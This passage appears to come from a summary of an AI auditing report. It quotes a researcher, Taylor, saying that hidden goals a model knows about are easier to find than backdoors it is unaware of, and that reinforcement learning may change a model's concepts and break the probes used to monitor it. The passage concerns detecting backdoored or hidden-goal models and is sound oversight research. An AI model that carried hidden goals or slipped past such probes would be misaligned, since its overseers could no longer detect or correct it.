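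In a personal comment on the report, Taylor writes that people can usually find a hidden goal if the model is aware of it, but that isolated backdoors and other flaws the model is unaware of are much harder to catch. Taylor also wants researchers to measure whether a model's concepts change during reinforcement learning, and whether this makes it harder to train effective probes afterwards. Researchers could retrain their probes with the old labels if the model only represented the same concepts differently, but if it stopped using anything close to the human concept, the labels would no longer correspond to anything in the model.
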